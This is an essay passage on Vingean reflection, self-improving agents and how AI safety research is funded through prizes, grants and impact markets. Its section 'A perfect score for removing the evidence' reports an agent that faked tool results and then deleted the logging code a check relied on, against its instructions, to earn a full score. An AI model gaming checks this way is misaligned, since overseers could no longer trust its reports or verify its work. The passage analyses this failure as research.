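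In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure wrote the instructions for each improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can rewrite this procedure as well as the code that performs the task. Their gains on Polyglot were comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although they weren't designed specifically for coding. They also developed aids such as a permanent memory and a record of their performance. The improvement procedures they developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped when the task was grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

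In the main experiments, however, the language model, the tests and the method of selecting agents stayed fixed. The results show that a program can usefully edit more of its own code when an external process still evaluates the changes. The paper acknowledges that they don't establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

The judging can still go wrong. One experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine to address a fault in the underlying language model. When given very long input, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and made-up results without running the tool. For example, it could write that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

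To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers inserted special markers into the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, and it earned the second only if it used tools every time it called the model.

Over 150 cycles, one agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, by removing the code that logged the markers. The imaginary tool use continued, but the check could no longer detect it. The agent's instructions had told it not to change the markers, and the researchers had hidden the checking code from it. They found that this kind of gaming was even more common when agents could see the code.

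This was one agent in a small experiment that scored each agent on three tasks, so it doesn't show how often such gaming happens. But the test measured the contents of logs that the agent controlled, which shows why a high score may not be a good reason to trust a successor.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* gives a more general argument that no automated gate can always be right. For any gate, one can write a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it as an improvement and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. A time limit does block this trick, because the program runs out of time before it can finish running the gate.

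But time limits cause another problem, even without trickery. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks on a test, but too slowly to finish any within the limit, and that each rewrite makes it fast at one task but unable to do another.

| Rewrites | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
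| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test score rises every time, so the gate accepts all five rewrites, and the agent loses half its abilities. The example is artificial, and we might not mind losing abilities that were too slow to use. The loss matters more if the slow task is noticing a fault that takes a week to develop. The paper recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. It leaves open how quickly the true score could fall if the program that proposes the rewrites adapted to that schedule.

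### Trust over a limited horizon

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a compromise between proof and testing. They describe a program that reads its own source code, simulates itself for at most *T* steps, evaluates the result, and writes a modified version. Because of Löb's theorem, they require only "approximate successor trust" over the same *T* steps, rather than asking the program to certify its successor fully.

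This is a sensible goal, but the paper introduces it in one sentence and never defines it. Suppose it means being 99.9% confident that the successor will cause no flood in its first thousand steps. The program can't reach that confidence by simulating all thousand steps, because the Vingean principle rules out doing a more capable successor's work in advance. It could rely on general reasons instead, but somebody still has to supply them. The paper also doesn't show how the small errors add up over many successors, or why good behaviour for *T* steps should continue afterwards. The ten-task example shows that a limited test can approve a long series of harmful changes.

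The paper's proofs address other questions. One uses a standard theorem about programs with access to their own code to show that programs of this kind exist. Another shows that such a program could eventually turn itself into any other program, including one without its safety rules. This second proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it doesn't show which changes the program would choose to make. Tiling results are about that choice, and a program that could delete a safety rule may have no reason to do so.

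The paper concludes that a safety rule is unconditionally secure only if something outside the program enforces it. This follows from the theorem, and the fixed checker in the Lean experiment is a working example. The paper also proves that one version of its program, which accepts only rewrites it has proved beneficial, is equivalent to a Gödel machine. That version would presumably face the Löbian obstacle too, and the proof does not use approximate trust. Approximate trust over a limited horizon is therefore still a suggested answer to the obstacle, not an established one.

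### What a system can report about itself

An outside check on AI systems that help build their successors is only as reliable as the people who run it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* points out that its theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, but that person may still judge wrongly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the tests ran without human intervention, though the researchers monitored the agents' scores and code changes.

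An overseer could ask the system about itself. The evidence that Zhang and colleagues review in their paper on introspection is mixed. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a language model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests that the first model had some private access to its own workings. But Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models and found that the models predicted their own grammatical judgments no better than a similar model could.

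Vaugrante and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned models' own reports of how harmful they were closely matched their behaviour. They warn, however, that people can't rely on these reports entirely, because a model might be deceptive.

These findings matter for Vingean reflection because a predecessor needs reasons to trust a method whose results it can't predict. A system's account of its own method would provide those reasons if it were reliable.

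The review also covers work by Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that language models often did worse after revising their reasoning without outside feedback. This result is now old, and it is about how far AI can improve itself unaided rather than whether anyone's trust in a successor is justified.

An overseer who can't rely on a system's account of itself has to depend more on general knowledge, such as how the developers trained the system and how it has behaved. Vingean reflection is about when that kind of knowledge is enough. But the most Vingean of Demski's theorems requires certainty about how the successor makes its decisions, and nobody yet has that for a large trained network.

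## Why is progress hard to reward in advance?

A funder who wanted better theorems could specify what a result must establish and offer a prize to whoever proves it first. Nobody seems to have offered such a prize for Vingean reflection, but in 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety. The history of Vingean reflection makes it fairly easy to work out who would have won a prize for it.

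### Three prizes nobody offered

Suppose that early in 2013 a funder offers $100,000 for a design that escapes the Löbian obstacle. The rules require a consistent theory and an agent that can keep approving successors forever without ever using mathematics weaker than Peano arithmetic. Marcello's waterfall meets these rules, so the judges check the proofs and pay, even though the agent puts off its task forever.

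The funder then offers the same sum again, with an extra rule that the agent must press the button. The consistency waterfall and model polymorphism both qualify, although neither satisfied the researchers. The funder could hardly have included the missing rule in the prize, because the researchers were still trying to write it in 2015, as Demski's workshop report shows. Even then, Demski had to correct the imitation test after a reader objected.

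Tying the prizes to particular puzzles was perhaps a mistake, so the third prize goes to any theorem showing that an agent will leave its successor alone. The theorem about UDT 1.1 easily qualifies, although it is nearly trivial and violates the Vingean principle.

There are even easier ways to win. An agent that values every outcome equally never prefers to change anything, so it tiles. If the funder rules that out, the next entrant can submit an agent that assigns the lowest possible utility to every future in which it has modified itself. This agent also tiles, and it has no reason to repair a fault in its own code. Each exclusion would be sensible, but a funder can exclude only the bad answers that somebody has thought of.

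The thought experiment is a little unfair because it relies on hindsight and because not all of the money would have been wasted. The consistency waterfall is a small alteration to Herreshoff's design, so paying for the flawed version might have led to the better one sooner. A theorem with an easy proof can also be valuable. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right.

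Bessis, a mathematician who had already left academia for a start-up, announced his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped that somebody younger would do it, but he now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive. A prize for the waterfall might likewise have given people less reason to work on the problems the waterfall left unsolved.

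### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The judges of such a prize would have to check that the proof is valid, which a computer can do if the proof is formal. They would also have to decide whether the theorem captures the problem, which requires a view about what trust between agents ought to involve.

The more a tiling theorem assumes about the agent, the easier it is to prove. An entrant could assume that the agent believes all its future decisions will be good, as the second theorem in *Understanding Trust* nearly does, and the proof would still pass a proof checker. Demski and colleagues state their assumptions openly and call their results "basic", but someone competing for $100,000 might be less candid.

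The rules would therefore have to list the conditions entrants may assume. To write that list, the funder would need to know which conditions a realistic agent could meet, and the research is largely an attempt to find that out.

### What makes a good prize

Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (July 2026) compares prospective grants, or "push" funding, with "pull" funding, which rewards the work that made the most progress. Delaney thinks prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, when judges can easily verify a solution, and when the organisers want publicity and can get it.

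By these standards, the most promising prizes in AI safety are for hardware, such as a device that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. Engineers could specify in detail what such a device has to do and how much it may cost. Delaney is pessimistic about writing an equally detailed specification for alignment, or even for a narrow part of it. A grand prize for "solving alignment", perhaps worth billions of dollars, would have to depend on a diverse panel of researchers agreeing that somebody had done it.

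It isn't clear whether Vingean reflection meets the condition that funders can't predict who will succeed. Useful ideas have come from outsiders such as Weaver. But when Demski wrote his funding request, he knew of nobody else continuing the work, apart from students he planned to take on. Delaney advises funding an obvious candidate in advance. The best argument for a prize would be that it might attract new people, as the American defence agency DARPA's competitions for self-driving vehicles did.

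Verification is the condition that Vingean reflection clearly fails. A panel of experts could judge entries without detailed rules, but Delaney points out that this takes more work and that entrants may learn to please the judges. The field is so small that entrants would know exactly whom to please, and judges might have to rule on work by friends and former colleagues.

Publicity looks easier, since there is no obvious need for secrecy and an agent that never gets round to pressing a button makes a good puzzle. But researchers have already solved that puzzle, and it would be much harder to interest the public in the unsolved problem with κ.

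Prizes also discourage people from sharing unfinished work, which would be a serious drawback here. The researchers improved one another's half-finished designs at workshops and in comments under forum posts. Competitors for a large prize would have had a reason to keep their designs to themselves.

AI may strengthen that reason, because a rival with enough computing power might need only a hint. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize, in 88 hours. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of copying an unusual approach that he and a collaborator had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having access to their work.

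Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, provided that the winners share what they found. Marcello's waterfall would have been an ideal candidate, but the same few experts would still have had to recognise it as a promising failure.

A prize also pays nothing until the work is finished, and researchers may be too poor to wait or unwilling to take the risk. Delaney therefore recommends combining prizes with grants.

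### Why grants are difficult too

For this kind of research, it is very hard for a grant committee to guess whether a particular person or group will produce something valuable, even though the committee doesn't have to describe the winning theorem.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy examined five recent results that MIRI considered noteworthy, including Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on model polymorphism. Four technical advisers took part, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the group then met for a whole day. Even so, Open Philanthropy wrote that it wasn't confident it fully understood the research.

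The model polymorphism paper got only one outside reviewer, because people with the right background were so hard to find. That reviewer thought it was technically impressive. The advisers' overall verdict was much less favourable, and they compared the five results together to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

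MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. This may well have been true, but it isn't much use to a funder, who would see unimpressed reviewers either way. In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and suggested that it might have explained its results badly, or that their importance was inherently hard to judge from the papers alone.

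The following year, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It gave two main reasons. One was that it had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. The other was a very positive review of logical induction by a single machine-learning researcher, generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical overall, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable.

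Logical induction had been among the five results in the first review, but no outside reviewer saw it then because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reported that logical induction had proved "surprisingly useful" for several outstanding tiling problems. It came from work on a neighbouring problem, so a funder who paid only for work on tiling might have missed it. MIRI couldn't always predict its own progress either. For error tolerance, another of its research topics, it predicted modest progress in both 2015 and 2016 and reported limited progress both times.

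Demski's search for funding is a more recent example. He asked for $144,000 for a year's work in 2025, to cover full-time pay at $60 an hour (60% of what he thought he could earn elsewhere) and health insurance for two people. In mid-2024 he had applied to two funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him a $10,000 "speculation grant" but then turned down his application. The Long-Term Future Fund had not given him a definite answer when he wrote the Manifund request.

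By then he had found a private donor, from whom he expected $100,000. They took about six months, and paid some lawyers, to work out how to transfer the money. Small supporters were also giving him about $2,000 a month through Patreon. A year of these payments would bring the total to $124,000, which was $20,000 less than he had asked for, though he thought he could manage on $100,000 with some compromises. *Understanding Trust* came out in March 2025, apparently while he and the donor were still working out the transfer.

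Demski also warned funders that he might change direction. He was confident that he would spend at least three months on tiling, and he gave a 75% chance that it would take up at least 60% of his year. He also gave a 75% chance that at least 30% of his time would go to nearer-term work on language models. His willingness to switch seems sensible, since a researcher who finds a more important problem ought to work on it. But a funder who cared only about tiling could not be sure how much tiling work the money would fund.

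One case doesn't establish a general rule. The fund may have had better applications, and someone eventually offered to pay for most of the work.

### When proofs are cheap

AI has recently made proofs much cheaper. In August, Willison (2026) described ten mathematical problems that an internal OpenAI model had solved after at least a decade without progress on the main result. Each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. The $144,000 that Demski asked for would pay for at least 72 solutions at that rate, although OpenAI didn't disclose how much it had spent on problems the model failed to solve.

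Two months later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) notes that this proof came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean, and that almost nobody had yet understood any of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI.

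On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026) reports that the Lean version is 17 million lines long and has passed several independent checks. An attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same conjecture about algebraic circuits. When two companies can prove the same result on the same day, a prize for the first proof may only reward whoever started the computation earlier.

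These were all what Aaronson calls "crisply-stated problems". Each had an exact statement, often written decades before, and mathematicians agreed that it mattered whether the statement was true. Vingean reflection has no such statement. If a funder announced the first of the three imaginary prizes today, an AI model might find something like Marcello's waterfall within hours. The funder would have paid $100,000 for a few hours of computing and still not know what to ask for next. Choosing the right statement is now the scarce part of the work, and a prize for proving a given statement doesn't pay for it.

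Mathematicians are having a similar argument about their own field. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify, sometimes enough to teach them to students. In *Slopocalypse*, Woit thinks OpenAI exploited this by collecting as much credit as it could. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) recommends giving researchers less credit for the number of results and more for judging which questions matter.

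Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed many times. He expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together, as they already do with human proofs too long for one person to absorb.

In Vingean reflection, people could perhaps accept a proof that nobody understood, as long as they trusted the proof checker. But they would have to understand the theorem, because it would state what they could rely on the successor to do.

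Easily produced proofs could also help a funder choose which statement to offer a prize for. Before announcing the prize, the funder could ask an AI model for the most trivial design that satisfies the rules. If the model proposed an agent that values every outcome equally, the funder could change the rules and try again. Moshkovitz imagines a future in which mathematics is "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI can help to check and carry out. Testing the rules this way would work only if somebody recognised a bad answer, as the researchers did with the agents that never press the button.

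AI might eventually do that too. In Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026), a mathematician doubts that current models would have asked the questions that led to compressed sensing, a technique that made MRI scans much faster. That is a guess, because nobody has run the experiment. Delaney thinks advanced AI may later be able to help evaluate prize entries, which would be a reason to delay judging until the work is done.

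## How does retroactive funding work, and what happened where it was tried?

A retroactive funder promises to look at finished work in some area and pay for whatever turns out to be valuable, so it doesn't have to describe the winning theorem in advance, as a prize sponsor does. Researchers need income before that payment arrives, so many schemes bring in investors, who give them money now in return for a share of it.

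### From promise to payment

A scheme with investors usually works like this:

1. The retro funder announces which area it will pay for and what kinds of result it values.
2. A researcher proposes a project and issues an impact certificate, a tradable claim on whatever the project later earns.
3. Investors buy shares in the certificate, and the researcher uses their money to do the work.
4. When the work is finished, the funder decides what it is worth and offers to buy the certificate at that price.
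5. The funder pays everyone who accepts the offer in proportion to their shares.

Scott Alexander, who has run several trials of the idea, gives an example on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In it, he turns down a $50,000 proposal to lobby for an animal rights law in Norway because he expects the lobbying to fail. Two investors disagree, and each pays $25,000 for half of the certificate. The law passes. An animal charity that often funds such campaigns decides it would have spent up to $75,000 on such a law, so it buys the certificate for that amount. Each investor receives $37,500, a profit of 50%. If the campaign had failed, the investors would have lost their money and the charity would have spent nothing.

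The researcher can also keep some of the shares. If investors value a project at $50,000 and the researcher needs only $40,000, the researcher can sell 80% and keep the rest. A later payment of $100,000 would then bring the researcher another $20,000.

A conventional prize has fixed criteria and usually a fixed sum. A retro funder can leave both open until it has seen the results, so it could have paid less for Marcello's waterfall after learning that the agents never press the button. But investors then have to guess what the funder will like, so Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* advises funders to explain in advance how they intend to value projects, or to point to similar work they have paid for. Retroactive funding differs from a prize in degree, since a panel that rewards the best work of the year also judges after the fact.

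Paul Christiano, who also worked on several of the tiling designs, proposed certificates of impact as a way to buy and sell credit for doing good. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the blockchain project Optimism proposed paying for public goods retroactively. They argued that it is easier to agree on what has been useful than on what will be. *What happened to impact markets?*, a 2026 retrospective by the funding platform Manifund, credits Christiano's and Buterin's proposals with inspiring Manifund's trials.

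### How much is a success worth?

For a 2024 round, Alexander suggested that funders treat a finished project like a grant proposal, but adjust for the fact that its outcome is now known. Suppose a fund would give $20,000 to a proposed AI safety conference with an even chance of going well. If an investor pays for the conference instead and it goes well, the fund should pay $20,000 ÷ 0.5 = $40,000, because a certain success is worth twice as much as an even chance of one.

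Over many projects, the fund spends the same amount whether it pays before or after the work is done. Ten grants of $20,000 would cost $200,000 and produce about five good conferences. Paying $40,000 afterwards for each of five successful conferences would also cost $200,000, but the fund would no longer have to work out which organisers are competent.

The investors spend $200,000 and on average get $200,000 back, so they earn nothing for waiting or taking the risk. They profit only if they choose better than the fund would have. If eight of their ten conferences succeed, for example, they receive $320,000.

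A critic raised a harder case in an online discussion of the round. A project costs $10. The funder thinks it has a 1% chance of producing $100 of value and will otherwise produce nothing, so its expected value is $1 and the funder turns it down. A shrewd investor thinks the chance is much higher and pays the $10. The project succeeds. How much should the funder pay?

Alexander's rule doesn't give a clear answer, because the funder would never have made the grant. Dividing the $10 cost by the funder's 1% gives $1,000, ten times what the result is worth. Dividing $1, the most the funder would have paid beforehand, by the same 1% gives $100. A defender of the scheme thought $100 was right. If the funder's estimate is correct, 99 out of 100 such projects will fail and cost it nothing, so it will spend an average of $1 on each, which is what it thought each was worth.

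### Who keeps the surplus?

The critic replied that a funder that always pays full value gains nothing. Suppose Alice needs $1 for a project that will certainly be worth $10 to the funder. With an ordinary grant, the funder spends $1 and gains $9. If it pays $10 afterwards, that $9 goes to Alice or her investors. Alice could even deliberately write a bad proposal so the funder turns her down, then pay the $1 herself and collect $10.

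One answer is to let funders choose first, as happened in 2024, so that they can support the obvious bargains with ordinary grants before investors see them. Another is to price a finished project against the funder's average return rather than against the weakest project the funder would still support. If a fund accepts anything that yields 10 units of good per dollar but gets 12 on average, it would pay $100 for a result worth 1,200 units, instead of $120.

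A funder could also repay the investment in full and pay for only part of any value above it. If the funder paid for half of that extra value, the $10 project would earn $10 + ½ × $90 = $55, and Alice's would earn $1 + ½ × $9 = $5.50.

How much the funder can safely hold back depends on what investors believe. An investor who gives the $10 project a 20% chance of success breaks even if success pays $50, so a payment of $100 is twice what was needed. An investor who gives it a 12% chance needs more than $83. The funder doesn't know these estimates when it makes its promise, and if it promises too little, nobody invests. Part of the surplus it gives up therefore goes to attracting projects that it would have rejected. The funder gets nothing for the surplus it gives up on a project like Alice's, which it would gladly have funded for $1.

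None of these rules deals with projects that do harm. An investor can lose only the original stake, however much damage the project does. Suppose a $10,000 project has a 20% chance of doing $100,000 worth of good and an 80% chance of doing $100,000 worth of harm. On average it does $60,000 worth of net harm, but an investor who counts on full payment for a success expects to get back $20,000 on average, twice the project's cost. An early proposal for impact markets addressed this risk by suggesting that funders consider what the founders had intended as well as how the project turned out.

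### Manifund's rounds

Manifund has run a series of trials. The table summarises them, with a dash where its accounts give no figure.

| Round | Investors put in | Paid out afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting projects, 2023 | $33,220 | About $31,000 | 3 of 18 projects made money for investors |
| Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest, 2023 | – | $225,000 in contest prizes | Certificates for 5 essays, none of which won |
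| Projects for users of the prediction site Manifold, 2023–24 | – | $16,000 | The best projects had no money from investors at the start |
| Essays for the newsletter ChinaTalk, 2023–24 | Nothing | $6,000 in prizes | The certificates confused competitors |
| ACX Grants, 2024 | About $50,000 | – | Investors funded 12 projects |

In the 2023 round, Alexander promised at least $20,000 for forecasting-related work. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* describes how five judges valued each project after about six months. Alexander had planned to pay the median of their valuations, but then only one project would have made money for its investors. He and Manifund's Austin Chen raised their offers for two others they especially liked.

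The one clear success was a course on rationality at the University of Maryland. An investor had bought the whole certificate for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. The teacher received none of the $7,500 because he had sold every share, though Alexander invited him to ask for some of his expenses. Alexander also tried valuing the course by the careers and donations of its future students and got about $100,000, but he suspected that this method exaggerated the value of education projects.

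The investors were supposed to predict what the judges would want, but did so badly. Their biggest investment, $8,000, went into subsidising a prediction market, and the judges had trouble seeing what it added to the many that already existed. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site based on prediction markets, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project in the round. Austin Chen admitted in *Austin's Scores* that the site had looked like a scam to him. He also thought Alexander had chosen better projects himself in an earlier round of ordinary grants, although that round had offered more money and may have attracted stronger applicants.

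One project, Devansh Mehta's impact market for investigative journalism in India, wasn't finished when the judging began. The judges therefore had to predict how it would turn out, which retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary. Four of them gave it a low value, but the fifth recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median was $1,000. Alexander let Mehta and his main investor either take the $1,000 now or keep the certificate and sell it later, for up to $10,000 if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed.

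Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. Manifund suggested 6 in its reply on Astral Codex Ten, then raised its score to 7 in its review of the whole year. All three scores seem defensible. The trial showed that the mechanism could work from start to finish, but not that it chose projects better than a grant committee would.

The essay contests gave investors little to do, because they could buy shares only after an essay was written, when its author no longer needed money to write it. In the Manifold round, evaluators made offers every month to give people quicker feedback. Nobody accepted an offer before the last month, because the offers covered only the work done so far and everyone expected the final value to be higher. The evaluators also found the job slow and not much fun, and the last valuations came a month late. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

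### The promise that nobody could apply

In the more ambitious 2024 round, Alexander's grant programme, ACX Grants, first gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects. Applicants it had turned down could then look for investors. The following year's ACX Grants and four established funds agreed to consider buying the results. Together they gave away very roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, but they hadn't set aside a specific amount for certificates.

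Running something like a stock market in the United States requires approval from regulators, so investors could not keep their winnings and could only donate them to other charities. *Invest in ACX Grants projects!* presented this as a test of judgement, in which people who chose well would have more to give away and everyone would learn how good their guesses had been.

Few investors came, so Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. The donor behind this money later added $5,000 to the budget of one volunteer whose comments were especially thoughtful. The volunteers allocated about $17,000 and mostly enjoyed it, but some found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing, and others disliked having to think about profit. The volunteers also had a harder choice than the grant committee, which had already funded the obviously good projects.

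Alexander had warned that he wouldn't buy a certificate he valued at less than half its starting price, because he didn't want to deal with many tiny sales. So if a $10,000 project partly succeeded and he valued it at $4,000, its investors could get nothing from him.

The pricing rule was hard to apply when the time came to judge the results. Alexander had promised to hold finished projects to the same standards as new proposals, but only finished projects have a record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, he called the promise "meaningless/underspecified". He considered asking experts what each outcome was worth, or disguising the finished projects as new charities to see whether the experts would fund them, but he couldn't think how to make the disguise work. The critic with the $10 project had pointed out much the same problem before the work began.

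Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announces 42 grants chosen from 654 applications. Manifund's 2026 retrospective doesn't give a final figure for what investors in the 2024 certificates received.

### Optimism's rewards for builders

Optimism, which runs a network of blockchains built on Ethereum, has tried retroactive funding on a far larger scale. It set aside 850 million of its OP tokens to reward people whose work had helped the network. In 2024 it paid 20 million OP to more than 400 builders over three rounds, without investors in between.

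Optimism acknowledges in *Retro Funding 2025* that it still didn't reliably support important contributions and lacked enough evidence that the rewards had caused significant growth. A developer of popular programming tools said that payments were too infrequent and unpredictable to rely on. Even Protocol Guild, a group of Ethereum developers that had received the most, thought its rewards were out of proportion to its contribution.

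Part of the trouble was the voting. A panel scored each project, and Optimism used the median score. In two of the 2024 rounds, the rewards varied very little, so a builder who had contributed a great deal might get only slightly more than one who had contributed a little. The rules also kept changing. Each category had one round a year, and Optimism announced the details shortly beforehand, so some builders who had counted on a reward found out late that they weren't eligible.

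For 2025, Optimism planned to pay more regularly and to base rewards on measurements, such as activity on its blockchains and how many other programs depend on a piece of software. Experts would review the results and adjust the formula. Optimism recognised that a measurement becomes a worse guide to value once people can earn money by raising it, so the formula would have to keep changing. It also narrowed the programme to areas where it had good data. This is a sensible way to reward software, but a theorem about trust between agents produces far less data.

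### A market without a buyer

The team behind Impact Markets, a platform later renamed GiveWiki, couldn't find anyone to promise to pay later for successful work, which retroactive funding depends on. One of its plans was to chain retro funders together, with some paying out sooner and others much later. The team worked on this for about two years. But the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose money had supported much of this kind of philanthropy, collapsed in November 2022, and the team found no more retro funders after that.

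Manifund also considers the retro funder the hardest participant to recruit. Most donors want their money to make something happen, and are hard to persuade to pay for work already done. Investors might also reasonably worry that a fund that intends to buy certificates in two years could by then have less money or different priorities.

### Prizes for alignment theory

Several prizes in AI safety have also rewarded finished work. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano describe the first round of their AI Alignment Prize in *Announcement*. The round ran from 3 November to 31 December 2017 and drew more than 40 entries. They awarded a total of $15,000 to six winners, three times what they had planned to spend, and immediately opened another round under the same rules.

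After 16 awards, some readers complained that the prize was paying for work that would have happened anyway. One had stopped thinking about entering because most winners seemed to be established people. Another observed that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to focus on it.

That wasn't quite true. One winner had developed his entry in his spare time, while taking courses and doing research on designing molecules, and had no research funding during the school year. Another entrant thought that without the prize, their essay on the "learning-theoretic agenda", a mathematical approach to alignment, would probably have been written much later or not at all. They were usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but thought the essay would suit the prize.

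A defender argued that the early rounds would inevitably reward people who were already doing the work. Newcomers would need to see that the money kept coming before they spent six months on an idea, and that might take more than a year of prizes. The defender therefore wanted organisers to commit at the start to continuing the prizes for some time. Another participant thought instead that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring would help beginners more than a contest. The comments come from a handful of people and can't settle this, but they suggest that a retroactive payment changes what people do only if they expect it early enough to plan around it.

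The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, were for work on two specified problems. The first was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. The second was how to design a capable agent that doesn't interfere when people want to shut it down. This second problem is close to corrigibility, which Demski and colleagues count as one direction of trust.

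Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda also had a prize for contributions, now closed. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations*, a directory of forum posts, lists Kosoy's September 2022 announcement of the "prize and fast track to alignment research" at ALTER, an Israeli research organisation. The "fast track" offered a way into doing such research as well as money.

### Manifund's verdict in 2026

Early in 2026, Manifund proposed a conference session on the future of impact markets, but nobody signed up, even though Christiano and Alexander were among the conference's speakers. *What happened to impact markets?* recounts this and concedes that Manifund's original plan to prove the idea through small trials didn't work, because at that scale the benefits weren't worth the complication. Few people can judge an unproven project the way a good start-up investor would, and coordinating them over a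 few thousand dollars takes a lot of effort.

Manifund still considers impact markets the best system known for coordinating large-scale philanthropy. It argues that markets can solve allocation problems that central planners can't, and that this matters more now that people who made fortunes from AI are giving money away. It also hopes that language models will make unusual assets cheaper to price. These are reasons to expect a large market to work better than a small one, but the trials tested none of them.

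The retrospective suggests that it would be simpler for new organisations to set up as companies instead of charities. A charitable fund could then buy ordinary shares early on, and a larger fund could later pay the company for good work. Company law already covers how to divide the money. But many AI safety organisations are charities and can't sell shares, so Manifund plans to demonstrate the idea with imaginary money first.

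*When you donate can matter more than where* calculates what an imaginary stake in Timaeus, an AI safety research group, would be worth. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 through Manifund. In 2026, Resolution, a new organisation with several founders from Timaeus, had $160 million in funding. If Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of that, or $32 million, its value has grown to about 53 times what it raised in 2023, and Manifund's imaginary stake is worth $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had distributed through all its regrantors, people it gives budgets to make grants.

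Nobody paid this money, and the answer depends heavily on the 20%. If we credit Timaeus with 10% instead, the stake is worth only $3.8 million. The calculation also treats the money an organisation has raised as a measure of the good it has done, but a retroactive funder would still have to judge that good separately.

A commenter on the retrospective objected that most of the work an impact market paid for would have happened anyway, and that people won't respond to the incentive unless they are sure that good work will earn money. The commenter suggested limiting a market to graduates of one fellowship, giving the best grantees extra unrestricted money, or paying generously for work that applicants had already done. Manifund thought all three ideas were reasonable, but noted that a narrow enough market becomes a prize. Manifund was also willing to help run large retroactive payments if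 someone else supplied the money.

### Nothing yet for Vingean reflection

Nobody appears to have made a retroactive award, or offered a prize, specifically for work on Vingean reflection or tiling. The money Demski raised after leaving MIRI was to support him while he worked, and didn't depend on anyone's later judgement of the results.

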